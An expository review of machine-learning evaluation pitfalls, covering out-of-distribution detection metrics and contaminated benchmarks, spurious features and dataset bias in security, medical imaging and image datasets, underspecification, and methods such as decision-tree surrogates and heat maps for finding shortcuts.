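A threshold turns the score into a decision. A tester might run MSP on 1,000 familiar images, sort them by confidence, and place the threshold just above the 50 lowest scores. The system then flags every input that scores below it, including about 5% of familiar ones.

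### What the two usual measures report

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. For example, if three familiar images have confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.70 and 0.50, the unfamiliar image has the lower confidence in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 83%.

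The other measure, FPR@95, is an error rate at a single threshold, but papers define it in two ways. Bitterwolf and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector also accepts. Zhang and colleagues set it to flag 95% of unfamiliar inputs and report the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags.

The two definitions of FPR@95 can give very different results. Suppose unfamiliarity scores follow bell curves, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for familiar inputs, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 for unfamiliar ones. The detector's AUROC is 91%, and its FPR@95 is 25% under the first definition and 61% under the second. The figures below are miss rates, meaning FPR@95 under the first definition.

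### The base rate

Neither measure depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, but the share of alarms that are correct does. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If it receives 100,000 inputs and one in 1,000 is unfamiliar, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs and also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are correct. If one input in ten were unfamiliar, 68% of the alarms would be correct.

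If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, the detector in this example has an AUROC of 99%, which would look excellent on a benchmark. But if only one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the operator would have to tighten the threshold until the detector caught only 22% of unfamiliar inputs to make nine out of ten alarms correct.

Ma, Zou and Liu, in *A Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a decision rule that keeps the expected share of false alarms among all alarms at a chosen level. The rule can't make the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap less, so reducing false alarms still means missing more unfamiliar inputs. Whether 2% is good enough depends on what the system does after an alarm. It may be fine if the system only saves the photograph for someone to label later, but not if it makes the car brake.

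### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar test set

ImageNet-1K, the usual version of ImageNet, has 1,000 classes, so it is hard to find images that contain none of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common "unfamiliar" test sets. Some sets included whole classes that overlapped with ImageNet's, such as "hayfield", which overlaps with ImageNet's "hay". Other images happened to contain an object from an ImageNet class, such as a zebra in a set of striped textures.

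These mistakes lower the scores of good models. In one photograph of a desert road, a strong network recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet class, and the benchmark counted its confidence as an error. A weaker network recognised nothing and got credit for rejecting the image. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images from a test set called Species, one network's measured miss rate fell by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis detector and 25.6 points with MSP. The faulty images had therefore also hidden part of the difference between the detectors.

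*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong recent network. For each test set, the table shows the lowest miss rate among the detectors and the share of images that Bitterwolf and colleagues found to be familiar.

| Test set | Images with a familiar object | Lowest miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% |
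| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% |
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% |
| NINCO | None (all checked) | 16.9% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | None (all checked) | 65.0% |

The 25.3% miss rate on Places is lower than a perfect detector could achieve. A perfect detector would accept 95% of the images with familiar objects, giving it an apparent miss rate of about 57%. The lower figure means that the detector rejected many images it should have accepted, and choosing the detector with the lowest miss rate rewards those errors.

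Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 individually checked images from 64 classes. They concluded that many detectors work better than earlier tests had suggested, but average scores still hide large failures on particular classes. Their best detector missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which are easy to confuse with ImageNet's sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. Some detectors that did well on photographs also failed on plain black, white or grey images, which a broken camera might produce. The Mahalanobis detector failed several such artificial tests on at least 21 of 26 networks.

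Rozumnyi and colleagues found 655 unfamiliar images in ImageNet's validation set, where people had given them wrong labels. One was a tropical fish labelled as an electric ray. Every combination of network and detector they tried had a miss rate of at least 51%. These images are unusually hard because human labellers had already mislabelled them, so the result doesn't estimate how often a detector would fail in ordinary use.

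A test can also fail because the "unfamiliar" class was in the training data. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured an AUROC of 32.6% on scanned documents, far below chance. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, although the model had trained on them and the detector had used them as examples of familiar documents. After Balachandran removed memos from training, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. An audit of 24 standard benchmark pairs flagged one pair of closely related image datasets, which Balachandran attributes to the pair's difficulty rather than to a leak.

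### Rankings that depend on the test

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) created the first version of OpenOOD because researchers were testing detectors on different data, which made comparisons unfair. The 2023 version covers about 40 methods, none of which was consistently the best. The table shows the AUROC of four detectors. "Near" test sets are harder to distinguish from the familiar data than "far" ones. The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to similar training images, while ASH removes most of a late layer's activity before computing a score.

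| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

The two ImageNet columns use the same network and the same familiar images. The nearest-neighbour detector trails MSP by five points on the near sets and leads it by five on the far ones, so changing the unfamiliar data alone reverses their order. Contamination may explain some of this, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found familiar objects in 41.6% of the images in SSB-hard, one of the two near sets. Results also depend on the network. ASH does much worse on transformers, while Bitterwolf and colleagues got their best result by combining the Mahalanobis detector with a transformer.

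Zhang and colleagues also tested whether detectors flag familiar objects in a new style. They added corrupted, restyled and newly collected ImageNet images to the familiar set, and the AUROC of most detectors on the near sets fell by more than 10 points. For MSP, it fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. A system with such a detector may therefore reject blurry or snowy images that it would have classified correctly.

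Tuning can also distort the comparison. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) examines detectors that use examples from one unfamiliar dataset to learn how to combine several signals. Testing on other images from that dataset rules out memorisation, but the detector may still have learned to recognise the dataset. As the combinations became more elaborate, the usual scores rose, but scores on a held-out dataset did not. Choosing a single setting on a designated validation dataset did not inflate scores in this way.

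### Do detectors measure the right thing?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training a classifier only on familiar classes does not require it to learn what sets those classes apart from everything else. A cat-or-dog classifier may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has the one feature the classifier uses to tell dogs from cats. Better test sets would not address this objection.

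Li and colleagues argue that a confidence score measures how unsure the model is about which known label to choose. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the model is unsure even though the input is familiar. When they compared these photographs with unfamiliar ones, confidence scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 networks, confidence-based detectors had an average miss rate of over 60%.

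A distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual, so it can miss an unfamiliar input if the network never learned the features that set it apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network's features for dogs and cats were almost the same, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%.

To estimate how well any distance score could do, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones. Even with the largest network they tested, the classifier's error (100% minus AUROC) on a hard test set was over 5%. They call this error irreducible, but a non-linear classifier might separate the features better, so the figure is only an estimate of the limit. Real detectors did much worse than this classifier. Keeping only the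 most useful directions in the features raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

One common repair is to train the model with an extra "other" class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. Another common repair is to train the model to be unsure about a collection of outliers. This improved detection on most tests but cut accuracy on restyled and corrupted images of familiar objects by more than 10 points.

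Modelling the familiar data directly doesn't solve the problem either. In their one-dimensional example, familiar values have a mean of 0, unfamiliar ones a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction, for an AUROC of 86%. Flagging only high values gives 92%, because a value of −3 is rare among familiar inputs but even rarer among unfamiliar ones. The best score depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x | familiar), and only the denominator can be estimated from familiar data.

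### How detector builders respond

Some builders had already accepted part of this argument. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend likelihood ratios as a principled method. They largely agree with Li and colleagues on what to estimate, but the problem of how to model unfamiliar inputs before seeing them remains.

Others think many failures have fixable causes. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein trace the Mahalanobis detector's uneven results to large differences in the length of feature vectors, so they rescale every vector to the same length. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, this version or a close variant had the lowest miss rate for six of the eight ImageNet-trained networks, but the lowest of those six rates was still 64.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear winner partly to inconsistent testing, and think more varied training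 images and larger pretrained models are promising.

The builders' best evidence is the far column of the OpenOOD table, where ASH reaches 95.7%. A score can therefore be useful even if it measures unfamiliarity only indirectly. But this holds only for unfamiliar inputs like those in the test, and the evidence outside photographs is less encouraging. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that had not trained on unfamiliar examples had a median AUROC within one point of chance.

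Balachandran discusses Li and colleagues' argument directly and found further support for it. Once the leak was removed, a classifier with access to labelled unfamiliar examples separated the two groups with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no ordinary detector did as well.

Rozumnyi and colleagues show that the missing information could be the names of the unfamiliar classes. They used models trained to match images with text to compare each image with the names of the familiar classes and a list of other names. An image counted as unfamiliar if it matched the other names better. The best model missed 71.8% of the unfamiliar images without extra names, 51.3% with about 19,600 names suggested by a language model, and 6.0% with the correct names of the unfamiliar classes. Its features therefore held most of the information needed, but using it required knowing which unfamiliar objects to expect.

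## How dataset bias and spurious features hide flaws

A model can also fail on inputs that look perfectly familiar, like the road-sign classifier that relies on a concrete barrier. Its test set hid the flaw, and the same can happen with almost any dataset, for these reasons:

- Researchers usually gather training and test examples in the same way, often by shuffling one collection and splitting it.
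- A spurious feature that predicts the label in the training set therefore predicts it about equally well in the test set.
- A model that relies on this feature can score highly on the test set without having learned the task.
- High test accuracy therefore can't distinguish such a model from one that has learned the task.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring et al., 2020) gives the example of an intrusion detector, which looks for attacks in network traffic. If many of the attacks in its training data come from one part of the network, the detector may learn to recognise a range of addresses instead of signs of an attack.

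Suppose the test set has 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless connections, and that 950 of the attacks but only 50 of the harmless connections come from that address range. A model that checks only the address classifies 950 of each correctly, so its accuracy is 95%. If the attackers then move to addresses outside the range and the harmless traffic stays the same, the model catches no attacks but still classifies 950 harmless connections correctly. Its accuracy falls to 47.5%, slightly worse than random guessing.

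A larger test set wouldn't reveal the problem. With 200,000 connections instead of 2,000, the standard error shrinks from 0.5 percentage points to 0.05, but the score is still 95%.

Training can favour the spurious feature. Suppose that suspicious commands identify 90% of attacks and wrongly flag 10% of harmless connections, regardless of the address. When the address and the commands disagree, the address is right about twice as often as the commands. The most accurate rule therefore always follows the address. Adding the commands doesn't improve the score, although they would still work after the attackers moved.

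Time-ordered testing does not rely on the first premise, but it exposes a spurious feature only if the feature's link with the label has changed between the training and test periods.

### Ten pitfalls and 30 papers

The address range is an example of one of ten pitfalls that Arp and colleagues identify in security research that uses machine learning:

1. Sampling bias: the data don't represent the situation in which the system will work.
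2. Label inaccuracy: some labels are wrong, or become wrong over time.
3. Data snooping: training uses information that wouldn't be available in practice, such as data from the future.
4. Spurious correlations: the model relies on features that have nothing to do with the security problem.
5. Biased parameter selection: researchers tune settings or thresholds on the test set.
6. Inappropriate baseline: they don't compare the system with simpler methods.
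7. Inappropriate performance measures: they report a score that hides what matters in use, such as accuracy when attacks are rare.
8. Base rate fallacy: they overlook how many false alarms a low error rate produces when most inputs are harmless.
9. Lab-only evaluation: they test the system only under artificial conditions and don't discuss its practical limits.
10. Inappropriate threat model: they ignore attacks on the model.

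The team then reviewed 30 papers from a decade of four leading security conferences. Two reviewers read each paper and discussed it with a third, who could settle disputes. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. The papers discussed only 22% of the problems the reviewers found.

Spurious correlations were present in 20% of the 30 papers reviewed. The true share may well be higher, because the reviewers gave papers the benefit of the doubt and often couldn't tell whether a model relied on spurious correlations if the paper didn't try to explain its decisions. All 30 papers had at least three pitfalls, including DREBIN and TESSERACT, which were both by members of the review team. TESSERACT had itself set out rules for time-ordered tests.

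Arp and colleagues also surveyed the people who wrote the papers. They contacted 135 and heard from 49, who had worked on 13 of the papers. All 49 agreed that their own paper might suffer from at least one pitfall, and on average they reported 2.8.

The 30 papers were not a random sample, and a pitfall doesn't necessarily change a paper's conclusions. Arp and colleagues ran experiments in four areas of security to find out how much the pitfalls can matter.

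### What the four experiments found

The first experiment concerned Android malware. AndroZoo is a large public collection of apps from 18 sources. About 80% of the apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of those flagged by ten virus scanners come from Chinese app stores. A researcher who ignores this will tend to collect harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese stores, and a detector can then score well by recognising the store.

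Arp and colleagues trained a classifier on DREBIN's features, using apps from different combinations of stores, including the Chinese stores Anzhi and AppChina. Each combination had 10,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious apps.

| Source of harmless apps | Source of malicious apps | Malicious apps caught |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play | Anzhi and AppChina | 96.4% |
| Google Play | Google Play | 84.6% |
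| Anzhi | Anzhi | 80.1% |
| AppChina | AppChina | 76.2% |

The difference between the first two rows could arise because malware on Google Play is harder to detect. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the last two rows use malware from the same Chinese stores as the first row, and the classifier does much worse when the harmless apps also come from those stores. In the mixed dataset, the web address play.google.com was also one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app.

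Between the first and second rows, the share of malicious apps that the classifier missed rose from 3.6% to 15.4%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten out of every eleven apps were harmless.

Programs that identify who wrote a piece of source code had a similar weakness. Arp and colleagues tested two of them on 1,632 files that 204 people had written for a Google programming contest. Most contestants reuse a personal template, which often includes code that the current task doesn't need. Removing unused code from the test files reduced both programs' accuracy by 48%. When the researchers also removed it from the training files and retrained the programs, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original. Programming style was therefore enough to identify most authors, but the programs had relied heavily on template code when it was available.

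The evidence against VulDeePecker, which uses a neural network to look for security flaws in code, is less direct. Its dataset has 39,757 code fragments, of which 26% contain a flaw. Arp and colleagues noticed that some buffer sizes occurred almost entirely in safe code. For example, 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32 were in safe code. But VulDeePecker replaces numbers with generic labels before the network receives the code, so the network can't have read these sizes directly.

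Two other findings are more convincing. VulDeePecker also cuts each fragment to 50 tokens, or units of code, which leaves some fragments without enough information to tell whether the code is safe. Any success on those fragments must come from something other than analyzing the flaw. The team also trained a simple linear classifier that only looks for short sequences of tokens. This classifier was 18 times smaller than VulDeePecker, but at the same false-alarm rate of 2.9% it found 96.3% of the flaws, compared with VulDeePecker's 81.8%. A network that had learned how the parts of a program work together should have had an advantage over the simple classifier.

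The last experiment used two hours of recorded traffic from a network of three computers and nine smart devices, during which malware called Mirai spreads. Kitsune, an intrusion detector made up of 13 small neural networks, computes 115 features for every packet of data. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that only counts packets in a ten-second window. The rule raises an alarm if the count falls outside the range

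Q₁ − 1.5 · (Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + 1.5 · (Q₃ − Q₁)

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles of the counts in clean traffic. If half of the clean windows have between 200 and 300 packets, for example, any count below 50 or above 450 triggers an alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of malicious packets and Kitsune 88.2%.

The packet-counting rule worked well because the attack greatly changed the volume of traffic, and all harmless activity seemed to stop when it began. A real infection would probably account for a tiny part of a network's traffic. The rule's success is therefore evidence of a fault in the dataset, not that counting packets is a good defence. A high score on this recording also doesn't show that Kitsune needs its complexity.

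Arp and colleagues chose areas in which they had published, and they acknowledge that this selection was biased. Their experiments are good evidence that such flaws can greatly inflate a score, but they don't measure how often this happens.

When many researchers use the same dataset, repeating a study doesn't expose the dataset's bias. *Security of Machine Learning*, a report by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues on a 2022 seminar, summarises a talk in which Giovanni Apruzzese argues that peer review makes this worse. He says that papers using a well-known benchmark often say little about how the data was collected, and reviewers accept this because they know the benchmark. One of his papers, which used less familiar data, was rejected four times, each time partly because reviewers said details were missing when they were in the appendix. This is one researcher's experience, but some benchmarks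 do have well-documented flaws, including his example, CICIDS2017, a popular dataset for intrusion detection.

### Guessing which dataset a picture came from

If two datasets were both fair samples of the visual world, nobody should be able to tell which one a picture came from. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) tested this by training a simple classifier to identify a picture's source, using 1,000 pictures from each of 12 image datasets. On new pictures, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

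Some datasets contained mostly city streets and others mostly single objects, which made it easier to tell which dataset a picture came from. But when Torralba and Efros used only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, the classifier was still right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Side views were especially common in one dataset, and racing cars in another.

These differences affected object recognition. Car classifiers had an average precision of 53.4% on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5% on the others. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a car above pictures without one.

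The pictures without cars can be biased too. In a related experiment with six datasets, car detectors for three of them did 16% to 20% worse when Torralba and Efros drew the pictures without cars from all six. A dataset of boats has the same problem if it contains few pictures of water without boats, because a classifier can then succeed by looking for water.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with three much larger collections of internet images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A modern network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

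To rule out memorisation, Liu and He split one dataset into three random parts and trained a network to tell them apart. It could memorise the training pictures, but on new ones it did no better than guessing. They also repeated the original test after blurring the pictures, adding noise or shrinking them. Accuracy stayed at 68% or higher, so they concluded that the network was using more than technical traces such as compression.

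Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute this conclusion. The three collections contain pictures of different sizes, and resizing them all to 224 × 224 pixels leaves traces that depend on the original size. When they gave trained networks meaningless textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. Shrinking every picture to 112 × 112 pixels and enlarging it again reduced accuracy from about 85% to about 70%.

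Another test used only the difference between each picture and a copy that had been shrunk and enlarged again. Networks trained on these differences scored 88% to 89%, higher than networks trained on the pictures themselves. The differences consist largely of fine detail such as edges, which may still reveal what the picture contains, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems.

Saleknia and Sabokrou propose measuring content with DINOv2, a network trained without labels to represent images. They sorted its representations into three groups by similarity, without using dataset names, and the groups matched the datasets for only 47% of images. They take this as evidence that the datasets have similar content.

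But the grouping method finds the largest differences, such as indoor versus outdoor scenes, which may not be the ones that separate the datasets. A linear classifier trained on the same descriptions identified the correct dataset 66.9% of the time. Saleknia and Sabokrou chose DINOv2 because it is less sensitive to traces of resizing, so at least part of that score probably comes from content. The collections seem to differ in both content and processing, and 84.7% overstates the difference in content.

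The original classifier therefore had the problem it was supposed to detect. It did well on new pictures, but those had the same traces of resizing as the training set, so its accuracy couldn't show which differences it was using.

### A pneumonia model that recognised hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found this problem in medicine. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but about 1% of the others.

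A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUROC of 93.1% on new images from the same two hospitals, but 81.5% on images from Indiana. The higher figure came largely from telling the hospitals apart. About 91% of the pneumonia images in the combined data came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the other images. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUROC of 86.1%. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital separately, so that information about the hospital couldn't help, its AUROC was 80.5% at Mount Sinai and 73.3% at NIH.

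To test this explanation, they created training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was always 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 9% | 1% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 64.1% |
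| 1% | 9% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 84.9% | 68.3% |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on the hospitals it was trained on. In Indiana, it did worse in every unbalanced case than in the balanced one. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but in every unbalanced case the difference between the two columns is too large to be due to chance.

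A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the image to show left and right. Most parts of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so removing the marker would not have hidden it.

A model can still learn spurious features when it is trained and tested within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell whether a portable X-ray came from a ward or the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

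Testing a model at another hospital may not reveal that it relies on a spurious feature, because that hospital may share the feature. Doctors everywhere tend to use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to move, so a network that treats a portable scan as a sign of pneumonia could do well at every hospital in a test. But it would be little help to a doctor deciding which of several bedridden patients has pneumonia.

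Researchers can remove the spurious features they know about, but others may remain. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes networks trained to distinguish COVID-19 from pneumonia on chest X-rays. Earlier work had mixed children with adults and used low-quality images copied from documents. The new study avoided both problems and cropped the images to the lungs, but its networks still learned to use differences between the data sources.

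### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In the cases so far, models scored higher by using the spurious feature. A model can also end up relying on a spurious feature when a better model would have scored just as well. Suppose that in the intrusion example, going by the suspicious commands gave the right answer 95% of the time, as going by the address did. A detector that used the commands would then get the same test score as one that used the address, and chance could determine which detector training produced.

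D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good test scores. Underspecification is a problem when these models behave differently on other data.

One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how easily the disease spreads and D is how many days a person remains infectious. The rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second predicts about 5%. More early infection counts wouldn't show which is right.

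D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and other random choices in training. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first learned from 300 million other images. The table shows the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

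| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary images, but on pixelated images two copies typically differed by nearly three percentage points. The small differences in ordinary accuracy did not clearly predict which copy would do better on pixelated images.

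Underspecification of this kind explains only a small part of the failures in the table. ResNet-50 lost an average of 56 points on pixelated images, more than 20 times the standard deviation between copies, so every copy was probably bad at them. But D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the seed yields only some of the models that training could produce. Other choices might therefore produce larger differences.

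Models with similar test scores can still differ widely in a particular behaviour. The team trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. They all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test. The team then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and did the same for other jobs. The correlation between these results and the share of women in each job in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied on gender stereotypes much more than others.

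Researchers trained ten versions of a system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities differed clearly on the new one.

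A hospital that tests one version of a system on its own cameras can't assume that the result will hold after the supplier retrains the system, even if the supplier uses the same data and gets the same test score. But if several versions have equal test scores, a developer can choose the one that does best on the hospital's cameras without losing accuracy on the original test.

### Spurious for what purpose?

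Whether a feature is spurious depends on what the model is for. A company that only wants to block this week's attacks has good reason to use the attackers' addresses. Someone who wants to identify the contestants in a programming contest can use their code templates. Torralba and Efros accept that it makes little sense to speak of an unbiased picture of the world "without specifying the observer and the task". One could therefore object that researchers who call a feature spurious are merely replacing the model's task with one they prefer.

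Arp and colleagues agree that a correlation can be a valid signal in one setting and spurious in another. They recommend that researchers define the system's objective in advance, then check whether the correlations it has learned fit it. If researchers defined the objective afterwards, they could describe whatever the model turned out to do as its purpose.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the model's purpose, but a test score still isn't evidence that the model suits every purpose. The intrusion detector's 95% is a fair measure of how well it recognises traffic like that in the test set, which may be all that a company blocking this week's attacks needs. A company that wants to recognise attacks from anywhere would see the same 95%, although the detector is nearly useless to it.

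A model's purpose can change even when the label stays the same. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks are useful evidence for sorting old photographs by diagnosis, but nobody will have drawn them yet if the network is supposed to help a doctor decide whether a spot is suspicious.

The recommendation is harder to follow when a feature is partly relevant. A general intrusion detector might reasonably treat an address with a history of attacks as a warning sign, as long as it can also catch attacks from other addresses. An objective such as "detect malicious activity" doesn't determine how much weight the address should have. Developers also have to predict whether the correlation between addresses and attacks will last, which depends partly on the attacker. If attackers can easily change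 their addresses, a detector that relies on addresses is a poor choice even if the correlation has held in every dataset.

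## Methods for finding spurious features

A developer can only decide whether a feature fits a model's purpose after finding out that the model uses it. Test accuracy is little help, because the test set usually contains the same feature. Researchers have tried four other approaches, which differ in what the tester has to know beforehand.

| Method | What the tester has to know | What the method can miss |
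|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the model's answers | How to recognise a suspicious feature once the explanation marks it | Features that are hard to see, and substitutes for the marked feature |
| Intervention test | Which feature to change | Features that nobody suspects |
| Slice discovery | The correct labels for a varied set of examples | Features that have no exceptions in those examples |
| Blind baseline | Which information the task requires | Features mixed in with that information |

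### Replacing a model with a decision tree

An explanation method estimates which parts of an input led to a model's answer. Many such methods explain one answer at a time, for instance with a heat map over an image. Trustee, a tool presented by Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) in *AI/ML for Network Security*, tries to describe a whole model. It trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, to imitate the model:

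1. Label the training data with the model's own answers.
2. Train a tree on a random sample, such as 30% of the data. Find examples on which the tree and the model disagree, add them to the data again, and repeat about 50 times. Keep the tree that agrees with the model most often.
3. Cut this tree down to the branches that handle the most examples, since a full tree can have hundreds of questions.
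4. Repeat the whole process about ten times and return the tree that agrees best with the others.

Jacobs and colleagues tried Trustee on a published neural network that detects whether traffic comes from a virtual private network (VPN). The network reads 784 bytes per sample and had near-perfect reported results. The decision tree Trustee produced used only three of those bytes and gave the same answer as the network on every test example.

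All three bytes were near the start of the sample, where the contents have nothing to do with VPN use. Samples without VPN traffic always contained an Ethernet header, a block of addressing information, but about 90% of the VPN samples had none, so their later fields sat at earlier positions. Byte 49 was a protocol number, either 6 or 17, in most VPN samples, but in samples with the header it was part of a hardware address and usually higher. The network could therefore score well just by recognising this difference in file format.

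To check the tree, Jacobs and colleagues altered the bytes it used in the VPN samples to look like those in non-VPN samples, then did the same with longer stretches of bytes.

| Bytes altered in the VPN samples | Network's average F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.5% |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 95.5% |
| 32 to 63 | 85.6% |
| 0 to 63 | 73.4% |
| 0 to 127 | 39.8% |

Altering three bytes would have made the network misclassify every VPN sample if it had worked like the tree, but its score didn't change. The network could also use other cues in the headers. The tree could match it perfectly on the test set because the cues nearly always occurred together there. Agreement between a tree and a model therefore has the same weakness as test accuracy. Trustee led the researchers to a real fault in the dataset, but its account of the network was incomplete.

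Working out what byte 49 meant also required an expert. Jacobs and colleagues stress that finding a shortcut shows a model can't be trusted, but that a model may still be untrustworthy if no shortcut is found.

### Explanations when nobody suspects the feature

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help someone find a spurious signal without knowing what to look for. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. To confirm that a model had learned the signal, they added it to images the model had put in other classes, and counted the model as spurious if more than 85% of them moved to the marked class. They compared these models with normal ones, in which fewer than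 10% of the images moved.

The study covered three kinds of explanation: heat maps, concept scores and rankings of the training images that most influenced a model's answer. A concept score measures how much an answer depends on something the tester has defined in advance, such as "hospital tag". Heat maps and concept scores could reveal a visible signal when the tester knew about it and used images that contained it, but both struggled with the blurred background.

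Heat maps also gave false alarms by highlighting the tag in models that ignored it. On hand X-rays, the maps for normal models scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for similarity to a map that marked only the tag, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0.

A tester who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps of such images don't reveal the problem. Their figures are less clear-cut. For three of the four heat-map methods, the maps from spurious and normal models had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 on the X-rays, which they describe as weak. The maps therefore differed, but a tester with only one model has no normal model to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal a spurious feature, and argues that some may do so even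 when the tester doesn't know what the feature is.

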